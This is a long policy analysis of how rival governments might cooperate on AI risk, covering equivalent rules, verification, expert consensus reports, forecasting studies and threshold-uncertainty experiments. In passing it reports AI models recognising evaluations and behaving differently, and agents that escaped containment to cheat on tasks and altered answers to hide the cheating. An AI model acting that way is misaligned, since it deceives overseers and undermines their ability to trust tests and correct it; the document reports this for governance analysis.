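### Accepting different rules as equivalent

Governments that can't agree on a text could keep their own rules and accept each other's as good enough. In *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), Cambridge researcher Aleksei Turobov calls the underlying principle "functional equivalence", meaning that different national rules count as equivalent if they achieve the same result. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, NATO and the African Union. He reports that the bodies disagree about methods but are converging on what AI governance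 should achieve, such as data protection and accountability for algorithms.

Turobov's main example is transparency. Governments in the Asia-Pacific forum APEC emphasise having officials consider whether an AI-assisted decision is appropriate before anyone deploys the system. The Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 relies on common principles that each member applies in its own way. Turobov argues that all four approaches let people affected by a decision examine, contest and correct it.

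It doesn't follow from the documents that the governments' rules achieve equal results, though Turobov has better evidence that their aims are similar. For example, a woman who learns that software refused her loan may have nobody to appeal to, and an official who approved the software in advance may never hear of her case. Turobov also says that the bodies arrived at these aims independently, which should make the convergence durable. But he notes that the G20 endorsed principles written by the OECD, so some of the convergence is probably copying.

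Whether two rules are equivalent also depends on what they are for. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. The difference hardly matters to a government that wants statistics on accidents, but it matters a great deal to one that wants to warn other hospitals before the same agent attacks them. States A, B and C could therefore write their own laws without explaining their reasons, but they would have to explain them when judging whether each other's laws were equivalent.

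Something similar has happened with personal data. European companies can send data freely to a country if the European Commission decides that the country protects it to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission has approved three arrangements with the United States, in 2000, 2016 and 2023. The EU's highest court struck down the first two, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. The Commission and the American government both wanted trade to continue, but the judges asked whether the arrangements protected a fundamental right. Even so, companies were able to rely on the first arrangement for fifteen years.

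### Checking before trusting

Neither a shared text nor equivalent rules would show a government whether its rival was complying. In her August 2026 essay, Dong proposes starting with verification, or checks that let one party confirm another's conduct without relying on its word, and cites Cold War arms control as a precedent. Diplomats often propose rebuilding trust first and cooperating afterwards. Dong accepts the logic of this but says that "the order is wrong".

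Each side has a reason to doubt the other's assurances. According to Dong, Beijing cannot separate tests based on American companies' closed models from those companies' commercial interests. Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider has checked, even if the people making it are sincere.

Dong wants evaluators to test models before release for the ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, deceive and manipulate. Once a model is in use, developers would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. A common method is to add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If somebody alters an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and an outsider who holds a copy of the latest code can detect the change.

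Other cryptographic methods let a developer prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. A company in Hangzhou could in principle prove to an American inspector that a particular model had received a particular score on a particular test, while keeping the model's weights secret.

These methods leave some gaps. A developer can still leave events out of a tamper-evident record, which shows only that nobody rewrote the entries. A proven score is worth little if the test was poor. Dong acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that rivals will keep arguing about where to draw red lines and where test data should come from. She therefore wants checks to be continuous, independent and "jointly designed".

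Rivals have to cooperate to some extent before they can verify anything. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, points out that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so governments will probably need each other's help to check compliance. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars look to norms, transparency and confidence-building measures where formal verification is too difficult. These depend more on good faith. Dong claims only that verification lets governments manage with less trust.

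Less than a year after calling consensus unnecessary, Dong concluded that even strategic rivals "will need to agree" on how to test and monitor the most capable systems. The two positions are partly compatible, because she had never objected to practical safeguards and still doesn't ask governments to share a risk narrative.

In a shorter essay from June 2026, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Dong connects the two. She discusses fake videos that could inflame a crisis between China and the United States before anyone has checked them. She suggests giving officials time to consult before reacting, using compatible labels that show where content came from, and putting more authoritative records online for people and AI systems to use. She says none of these measures requires either side to set aside its disagreements. The two governments would need only a "modest shared recognition"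 that either could become a victim.

Dong goes further in her August 2026 essay. Rival "governance laboratories" could each have designed their own tests, but she now wants them to design some together. Her list of abilities to test also reflects a choice of priorities, since it leaves out unemployment and discrimination, two of the dangers she mentioned in 2025. A government that cared most about those dangers would have to accept somebody else's priorities for this measure, even if it kept its own everywhere else. The essay therefore completes her earlier argument about reasons but revises what she said about measures.

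### The least that states must share

Advocates of a shared assessment can object that every proposal of this kind requires the parties to already agree on part of what they claim to have set aside, because nobody can list incidents to report or abilities to test without some idea of what is dangerous. Stix and Maas concede that anyone who proposes an incompletely theorised agreement on AI is assuming that the problem is urgent, which others may dispute. Rawls thought that even agreement on principles of justice was "worthless" without shared rules for assessing evidence.

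The objection is correct, but it doesn't show how much governments must agree on. Rawls asked about his own theory, "what is the least that must be asserted", and negotiators can ask the same about each measure.

| Measure | The least the parties must share | What they can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency line between officials | An AI failure could look like a deliberate attack | Almost everything else about AI risk |
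| Compatible labels on AI-generated content | A technical format for recording where content came from | Whom false content mainly harms |
| Incident reports | A list of reportable events and a deadline | How likely the events are and which is worst |
| Recognition of each other's rules | The purpose of the rules and what counts as achieving it | The legal methods |
| Tests before release | Which abilities are dangerous and what makes a test fair | How likely misuse is, and what should follow a bad result |
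| A halt at a danger threshold | How much danger is too much and how to measure it | Why that much is too much |

For incident reports, governments have to agree on which incidents to list, but that takes much less agreement than ranking the risks. State C can accept that developers should report stolen weights even if it thinks loss of control is science fiction.

Governments may already agree enough to draw up a short list of dangers. GCSP identifies four that recur in policies across very different political systems: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably control. It calls these the risks "nobody disputes", but that is too strong, because it then describes the last as the most debated. Governments can still list a danger without agreeing on how worried to be about it.

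Testing models before release requires much more agreement. Suppose a model correctly answers difficult questions about viruses. One government may think this shows that the model would help a terrorist, while another may think that the hard part is the laboratory work, which the test doesn't measure. They could agree to run the test and share the score without agreeing on what it meant. But if they want the score to have consequences, they need something close to a shared risk assessment, at least for that ability.

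Many governments could not take part in that discussion as equals. Knight points out that a few companies control most of the skilled staff, computing power and means of evaluation. A government that can't run a test or check how someone else ran it in effect accepts another party's view of the danger. For such a government, training and independent laboratories may matter more than the wording of the agreement.

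### Shallow agreements and later breakdowns

An agreement that leaves out reasons can also leave out obligations. Stix and Maas give the example of a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", which commits no one to anything, unlike a certification scheme that specifies safety tests. They describe such a statement as the worst of both worlds because it discourages people from discussing their differences and doesn't produce a policy either. They recommend tying agreements closely to concrete actions.

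Governments that agree on a precise rule for different reasons may not realise that they disagree until the rule needs revising. According to GCSP, South Korean rules, a Chinese framework and a draft American law all use a threshold of around 10^26 computing operations in training to single out the most powerful AI systems. This threshold resembles one of Sunstein's examples, a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, which people can accept without sharing a theory of punishment. But as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, somebody will have to revise the number. A government that adopted it to catch dangerous models will want to lower it, while one that adopted it to spare smaller companies from regulation will want to leave it alone.

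Stix and Maas call such agreements brittle because the parties don't know where their agreement ends until a case divides them. Courts can settle these cases within a country, but rival states seldom have a court that both accept. Negotiators can reduce the danger by setting dates for review and putting the list of reportable events in an annex that is easier to amend than the treaty. They can also let a state withdraw from one item without leaving the whole agreement, and test the agreement on invented incidents like the four above before signing. Such a test might reveal a disagreement serious enough to prevent an agreement, but it would do so before anyone relied on one.

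The damage from a breakdown depends on the measure. If A, B and C stop exchanging incident reports after five years, they keep the reports they already have. If two states have agreed to hold back their most capable systems and one suddenly stops doing so, the other may have lost time it can't recover. Agreements without shared reasons are therefore better suited to measures that are useful from the start and whose collapse would do little damage.

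Shallow agreements can also grow deeper. The governments that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 had very different philosophies. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people agreed on the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". Their reasons mattered later, when governments turned the Declaration into binding treaties. This took until 1966 and produced two treaties instead of one, partly because Western and communist governments disagreed about which rights came first. But the Declaration had given both sides a text to work from. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, argues that people can use incompletely theorised agreements to make progress over time, even when they disagree about how to make it. Haas's study of the Mediterranean, where governments cooperated before their views of pollution converged, suggests that states can do this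 too.

But Stix and Maas warn that a quick agreement on one policy may end a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a better one. Ministers who have signed an incident-reporting rule might think they have dealt with AI risk and lose interest in testing models before release. Or the reports might alarm them enough to demand such tests. Which happened would depend largely on what developers reported in the first few years, and on whether anyone in government had the time and skill to read it.

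## Whether assessments of AI risk can converge

Governments that want to test AI systems together, or halt them at a danger threshold, must first agree on some of the evidence. Three international groups of experts, with members from rival countries, published joint texts on AI's dangers in 2026, although Dong thinks a unified account of the risk is unachievable. The groups agreed on a good deal about the present, but much less about how likely a disaster is or how much danger is acceptable.

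### What the experts agreed on

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report series at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report "a high degree of convergence" on its core findings: general-purpose AI has improved faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and methods of managing those risks are improving but still insufficient.

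The contributors disagree about how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. Those are probably the questions a minister would most want answered. Some narrower questions are also open, such as whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, and how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The conclusion doesn't attribute any of these disagreements to particular people or countries, but an earlier version recorded Ireland's dissent.

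The writers also made agreement easier by narrowing the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. In 2026 they limited it to "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems, and left the broader harms to others, including the UN's scientific panel.

The UN panel covers more subjects with fewer people. Its 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives, include two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian. Their *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) finds that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that most governments lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

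The panel calls its findings "a broad consensus" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. It doesn't say which members doubted which findings, so a government that dislikes a finding can suppose that some members disliked it too. The 40 members agreed only that a catastrophe might happen, but the co-chairs have gone further. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Maria Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high.

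Some of the panel's evidence also differs by country. Among American workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The American and Danish governments could therefore describe the danger to workers differently and both be right.

The third group agreed on what researchers should study. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei and from government AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. Xue Lan was on the steering committee. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets out safety research that even competitors could share with little disadvantage to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. It makes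 societal resilience, or preparing society to cope with failures and misuse, a main area of research because prevention had fallen short. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as granting an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

The three texts are not independent, because Bengio had a leading role in all of them and the Singapore organisers drew on the Safety Report for their research proposals. People who travel to a conference on AI safety have also usually already decided that the subject deserves more work. The texts therefore show that experts from rival countries can agree on wording, but they are weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

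| Kind of consensus | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Broad agreement on core findings | Broad agreement, with no member bound to every point | Draws heavily on the Safety Report |
| Priorities | Covers only risks from the most advanced systems | Covers a wider selection of "pressing" harms and benefits | Agreement on research topics |
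| Measures | Recommends no policies | Discusses possible responses without prescribing any | Principles for managing agents, but no government policy |
| Danger thresholds | Sets none | Observes that developers set their own | Lists agreed thresholds as work still to do |

The last row matters most for any rule that would halt a model. Developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but according to the United Nations panel, they define these thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification. The Singapore participants thought that companies and governments might gain by cooperating on thresholds, even with competitors, but did not propose numbers for governments to adopt.

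The groups didn't settle on a probability of catastrophe either. The Safety Report draws on forecasts of AI capabilities developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for 2030 developed with the OECD, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. But forecasts of capabilities don't estimate harm, and the contributors could hardly agree on the chance of a disaster while they disagreed about how severe the risks may become.

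### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to find out why such disagreements persist. In a 2022 tournament, it found that superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predicting events) thought human extinction from AI much less likely than AI experts did. Neither group persuaded the other. They may not have discussed the subject for long enough, so the institute gave a smaller number of people more time.

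*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes a project that brought together 11 specialists who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

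The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that would keep the human population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
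| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics had little to do with the small change in the concerned group's estimates. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI risk had been getting more attention from politicians and the public since the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either.

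The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, and gave fairly similar answers on whether it would eventually do severe harm. They disagreed mostly about how fast this would happen. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. It also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous.

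Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by about 2030, would change their estimates most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, were even weaker cruxes.

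Even such an important test would settle little, because a careful forecaster's estimate already takes into account the results she expects. In an invented example, a concerned forecaster sees a 60% chance that METR will find these abilities. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it did and 10% if it didn't, so her estimate today is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10, or 22%. A sceptic sees only a 20% chance of the finding, and would put the risk at 4% with it and 0.5% without it, so his estimate today is 1.2%.

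If METR finds nothing, the gap between the two forecasters shrinks from 20.8 points to 9.5. If it finds the abilities, both become more worried and the gap grows to 26. In this example, the test would narrow the gap on average only because the forecasters disagree about how likely METR is to find the abilities. If they agreed on that probability, and were right, the average gap would stay at 20.8 points.

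But people may be able to agree on policy even when their estimates of the risk are far apart. If METR finds the abilities, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, to 4%. A government that wanted to act whenever the risk exceeded 3% would now act on either forecaster's estimate, even though the gap between them has grown. A sceptic in the actual study thought policy should be no different for "a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying" than for a 25% chance, and other sceptics also called a 1% risk high. Governments may therefore be able to agree on some precautions without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, if all their estimates are high enough to justify those precautions.

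The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly. The concerned participants came through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. Ministers who have not made up their minds may be easier to persuade. They may also be influenced by other ministers, since a highly informative crux in each group was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds. This gives some support to the case for public statements of consensus, although people may follow their peers out of conformity as well as because the peers have learned something.

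The two camps have also been wrong in the same direction. According to a brief summary in The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had badly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI test results that then happened. The two groups had often agreed about the near future, but that agreement did not make their forecasts accurate.

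### Facts, forecasts and values

A newer study is much larger, though its subjects never had to answer each other. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised the following September, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast said about AI's dangers between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each, including unstated premises. They classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition or a value.

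They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same subject and looked for the premises that contradicted each other. On existential risk alone, this produced 9,182 pairs, of which 82% reached incompatible conclusions. They also separated basic disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a different disagreement. The table shows roughly what share of the basic disagreements came from each source, with definitions making up the rest.

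| Source of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what today's systems can do. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

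Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This is reassuring about the extraction, but less so about the later steps, where the language models decided whether two premises conflicted and why. The guests were also mostly experts or people close to the field, not officials.

If these results are right, they suggest that a report on the evidence may not end the dispute. Premises about current facts were the most common type, yet speakers contradicted each other about them much less than their frequency would suggest. The Safety Report's contributors similarly agreed about recent progress but not about what would follow from it. Koçak and colleagues think that new evidence can gradually settle disputes over forecasts and that research can narrow disputes over causes. They also warn that these disputes may harden into conflicts of identity and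 value if AI becomes a partisan issue.

The study attributes only a small share of disagreement to values, but it compares people who are talking about the same danger. It can show that LeCun and Yampolskiy both care about extinction, but not whether two people disagree about which danger deserves more attention, as Kamala Harris and the organisers did at Bletchley. Much of the disagreement between governments is of that second kind. Hulme and Sarewitz could therefore be right that values divide governments, even if experts discussing a single risk disagree mostly about forecasts and causes.

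### The evidence dilemma

Time might show which forecasts are right, but governments may not be able to wait that long. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Companies release new systems quickly, while researchers need time to observe the effects, collect data and check it. A government that acts too early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, the harm may occur before it acts. The UN panel describes the same dilemma.

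Suppose researchers need two years to find out whether a danger is real, and a safety rule would cost 1 over that time (all the numbers here are invented). If the danger is real, there is a 40% chance that it will cause a loss of 100 before the researchers finish, which the rule would prevent. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real expects to lose 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2 by waiting, so they would want the rule now. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5% expects to lose only 0.2, so they would rather wait. The rule is worth having if the chance that the danger is real is above 2.5%.

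The dilemma is therefore a good argument against demanding proof, but governments still need a rough estimate of the probability to decide when to act, and experts disagree most about that estimate. It also matters how hard a mistake is to undo. If officials never repealed a useless rule and its total cost reached 5, the dividing line would rise to 12.5%. A rule that expires automatically unless the evidence supports it should be easier for a sceptical government to accept.

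The evidence may also be misleading when it arrives. Dong had acknowledged that models might behave differently in tests, and some now do. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model's output identified the situation as a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its developers intended.

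One of the best cruxes from 2023 was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI models. Concerned forecasters had said they would worry less if years passed without such a finding, but this should reassure them less if models can hide what they are able to do. A sceptic who is waiting for a demonstration may still see clean tests as support for his view, so the same results could leave the two sides further apart.

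Companies add to the problem because they design most of the safety tests for their own models. The UN panel nevertheless considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests examining models' internal workings for signs of dishonesty, monitoring systems after release and expanding databases of incidents. These databases may be especially useful for persuading sceptics because they record what AI systems have done outside a laboratory.

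### Whether the events of 2026 narrowed the disagreement

Sceptics in the 2023 study had asked for real demonstrations of danger, and some came in 2026. In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents from leading companies that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Bengio spoke of "a moment of global awakening".

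AI had become more capable too. According to the Singapore Consensus, new models had increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Several developers also reported that their tests could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

Experts' descriptions of the danger changed within months. In February, the Safety Report stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to permanently escape human control. By July, the Singapore group was calling AI behaviour that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of worse to come. The statements are compatible, since a model can spoil a test without being able to escape permanently, but the later one clearly expresses more concern. Several people worked on both texts, so a change of contributors probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

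It is harder to say whether sceptics and worried experts have moved closer together. Bengio had been warning about catastrophe for years, so his alarm in September is not evidence that anyone has changed their mind. Donald Trump dismissed calls for new guardrails that same month. Asking the same 22 people the 2023 questions again would be more informative, but it might show that the incidents raised everyone's estimates without narrowing the gap.

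People can also interpret the same incident differently. LeCun had argued on the podcast that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Someone who agreed could see an attack that engineers detected and stopped as a sign that society is coping, while Yampolskiy could reply that the next one might be impossible to undo. The events of 2026 have probably reduced disagreement over whether AI agents sometimes act against instructions, but they have probably done less to settle whether people will keep catching this behavior in time.

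### Agreement among scientists, acceptance by governments

None of this agreement binds any government. Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, nominated experts to the Safety Report's advisory panel, but the panel "provided technical feedback only". The report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, Bengio, or of the governments that supported it, so China's nominee could comment on every chapter without committing the Chinese government to any of them.

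Governments can welcome the same evidence and still keep their own risk narratives. In his foreword to the Safety Report, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and help people adopt the technology. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for information technology, used his foreword to connect safety with inclusion and with fair access to computing power and data.

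The United States, whose government has the most influence over frontier AI, did not back the report. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) listed 30 countries on the advisory panel in November, and the final version listed 29 three months later. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the last one. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were avoiding international commitments in general. Many American experts still helped to produce the report. Its writers included people from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that reviewed the text.

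The UN panel had a similar reception in Geneva, despite its two American members. The US government took part at the working level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, talked about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

But a government can refuse to endorse a report without rejecting its evidence. Four months after the Safety Report came out, the White House ordered classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations, one of the main risks the report covers. It was acting on at least part of the danger without accepting an international description of it.

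A government can also accept the evidence and do little. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues observe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. For AI-generated sexual abuse images, they consider the science comparatively mature and blame poor adoption, a lack of common standards, and safeguards that users can remove too easily. Another assessment of those images would be of limited help while developers have too little reason to use existing filters and detection tools.

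## How uncertainty and disagreement affect cooperation in theory and experiment

Experts from rival countries can agree in a joint report that nobody knows the point at which a danger becomes a catastrophe. Economists call this threshold uncertainty, and they have used laboratory games to study how it affects cooperation. Most of the games were designed with climate change in mind, because ice sheets may also have a point of no return. The players are usually students and the sums are small, but researchers can change what the players know and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with governments.

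### A catastrophe at a known point

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten, with poker chips standing for efforts to limit emissions. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the simplest version, every player lost €15 if the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end.

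Players started with €11 for buying chips and another €20 that they couldn't spend, so nobody would go home in debt. Each player finished with €32.50 if all ten bought 15 chips, €20 if they all bought only the cheap chips, and €16 if nobody bought any. A player who bought nothing while the other nine bought 15 each would finish with €22.75, because the pool would fall short.

Holding out therefore brought no advantage, and the main problem was making sure everyone aimed for 150. This is a coordination game, although economists usually describe cutting emissions as a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, wrote that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

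The players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution before buying, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions.

| Pool needed to avoid catastrophe | Loss for each player | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 |

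Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, probably because even a €10 loss was enough to make holding out a bad idea. If AI is similar, governments don't need to agree on exactly how bad a catastrophe would be, as long as each thinks it would be bad enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Uncertainty about where the catastrophe begins is a much bigger obstacle.

### How much uncertainty is too much

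A player deciding whether to buy one more expensive chip pays €1 and gets €0.05 back, so the net cost is €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip within that range raises the chance of safety by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to a player who would otherwise lose €15. Buying is worthwhile only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so *R* can be no more than about 15.8. In general, *R* can be no more than *X*/(*c*<sub>B</sub> − *b*), where *X* is the loss, *c*<sub>B</sub> is the price of an expensive chip and *b* is what each chip pays back to its buyer.

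The group would still gain from more chips far beyond that line. One more chip pays back €0.50 to the ten players combined, so its net cost to them is €0.50. With a range of 100, it also saves them an expected €1.50, of which the buyer gets only €0.15. If everyone bought all 20 chips, the group would be safe and each player would finish with €30, but each would do better by leaving the expensive chips to others. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, like the middle zone of the earlier example with two states.

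In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students, reusing the results for two of the 2012 versions. In every version, the average threshold was 150 and the loss was €15.

| Possible threshold | Average pool | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 groups safe |
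| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 groups certainly safe, the others with a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 55% | No group safe |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 46% | No group safe |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 18% | One group with a 7% chance, the others with none |

Cooperation largely held with a range of 10 and collapsed with a range of 20, and the predicted dividing line lies between the two. Strict self-interest would require players to stop contributing altogether, but they still contributed something, which is usual in prisoner's dilemma experiments.

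Players' pledges were a poor guide to their purchases. As the range widened from zero to 100, the average pledge rose from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while the average purchase fell from 15.1 to 7.7. The least successful groups would have seemed the most ambitious to someone who saw only their proposals and pledges. In a questionnaire afterwards, players beyond the dividing line said they had chosen their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. Governments may have a similar motive when they sign declarations about AI.

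### Unknown odds and late warnings

Players in these games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but nobody knows how likely each possible threshold is for AI. Economists call a situation ambiguous when people know neither the threshold nor its odds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguity on 300 students in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2011). Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with €40, could contribute up to €4 a round, and lost 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold.

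All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. In each of two versions where players knew only the odds of each possible threshold, two groups in ten contributed that much. To create ambiguity, the researchers had one student in another room distribute 50 balls over the possible thresholds without knowing what the balls were for. The other players knew the procedure but not the result, and none of their groups reached €120. In a version with milder ambiguity, one group did.

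The players had proposed similar targets in every version, but under ambiguity the rest of the game depended more strongly on the start. In the version with the hidden balls, the group that contributed most gave €14 in the first round and €118 in total, while the group that contributed least gave €6 in the first round and €26 in total. Groups that shared the burden equally also did better. It is less certain that ambiguity is worse than known odds, because *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews earlier studies, some of which found no significant difference.

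Uncertainty may also shrink as a danger gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six a surprise warning halfway through a similar game. At first the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Groups that learned it was between $84 and $156 did no better than groups that received no warning. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, contributions rose sharply, and the average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 61%, compared with 42% without a warning. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 61% and 42% could be random.

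Even then, only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning contributed enough to be certain of avoiding disaster. This required $22 from each player, but most groups aimed for about $20 each, which left a 50% chance of disaster.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a later study by the same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, used 750 participants to test the effect of a warning that the threshold was closer than expected. When players knew the threshold and reaching it took half their money, all 25 groups succeeded. When it took three quarters of their money, only 16 of 25 did, so knowing the threshold precisely isn't always enough when reaching it takes more money. When groups learned halfway through that they faced the higher threshold, 7 of 25 reached it after a fairly precise warning and 9 of 25 after a very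 precise one.

In the same experiment, however, moderate uncertainty around the cheaper threshold didn't significantly reduce contributions. Hurlstone and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none. A report may therefore still do some good by establishing that a danger point exists, even if it can't locate it.

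### Agreeing that nobody knows

All the players in a group had the same information and faced the same uncertainty. Those who faced a threshold between 100 and 200 therefore had, in effect, a perfect shared risk assessment, yet their cooperation still collapsed. The results are better evidence for the value of precise shared knowledge, or of enforcement, than for shared assessments in general. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the natural threat is too uncertain, countries need penalties of their own, such as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions.

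The experiments don't test disagreement, because nobody in them disagreed about the odds, but disagreement might prevent cooperation in the chip game. Suppose that five relaxed players are sure the threshold is 140, five worried players are sure it is 160, and everyone knows this. If all ten believed the same number, whichever it was, they could coordinate on it. But the relaxed players want to stop paying once the pool reaches 140, so the more the worried players buy, the less the relaxed ones will. The worried players can buy only 100 chips between them and think any pool below 160 is useless, so they buy nothing. The relaxed players can't reach 140 alone, so they buy nothing either. Both groups are acting in their own interest, even though every player wants to avoid the catastrophe and thinks the group can.

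An enforceable deal would leave every player better off. If each relaxed player bought 14 chips and each worried player 18, the pool would hold 160. The relaxed players would finish with €34 each and the worried ones with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought anything. They wouldn't have to agree on who was right about the threshold. But someone would have to check the purchases, because a relaxed player who secretly bought nothing would expect to finish with €38.30.

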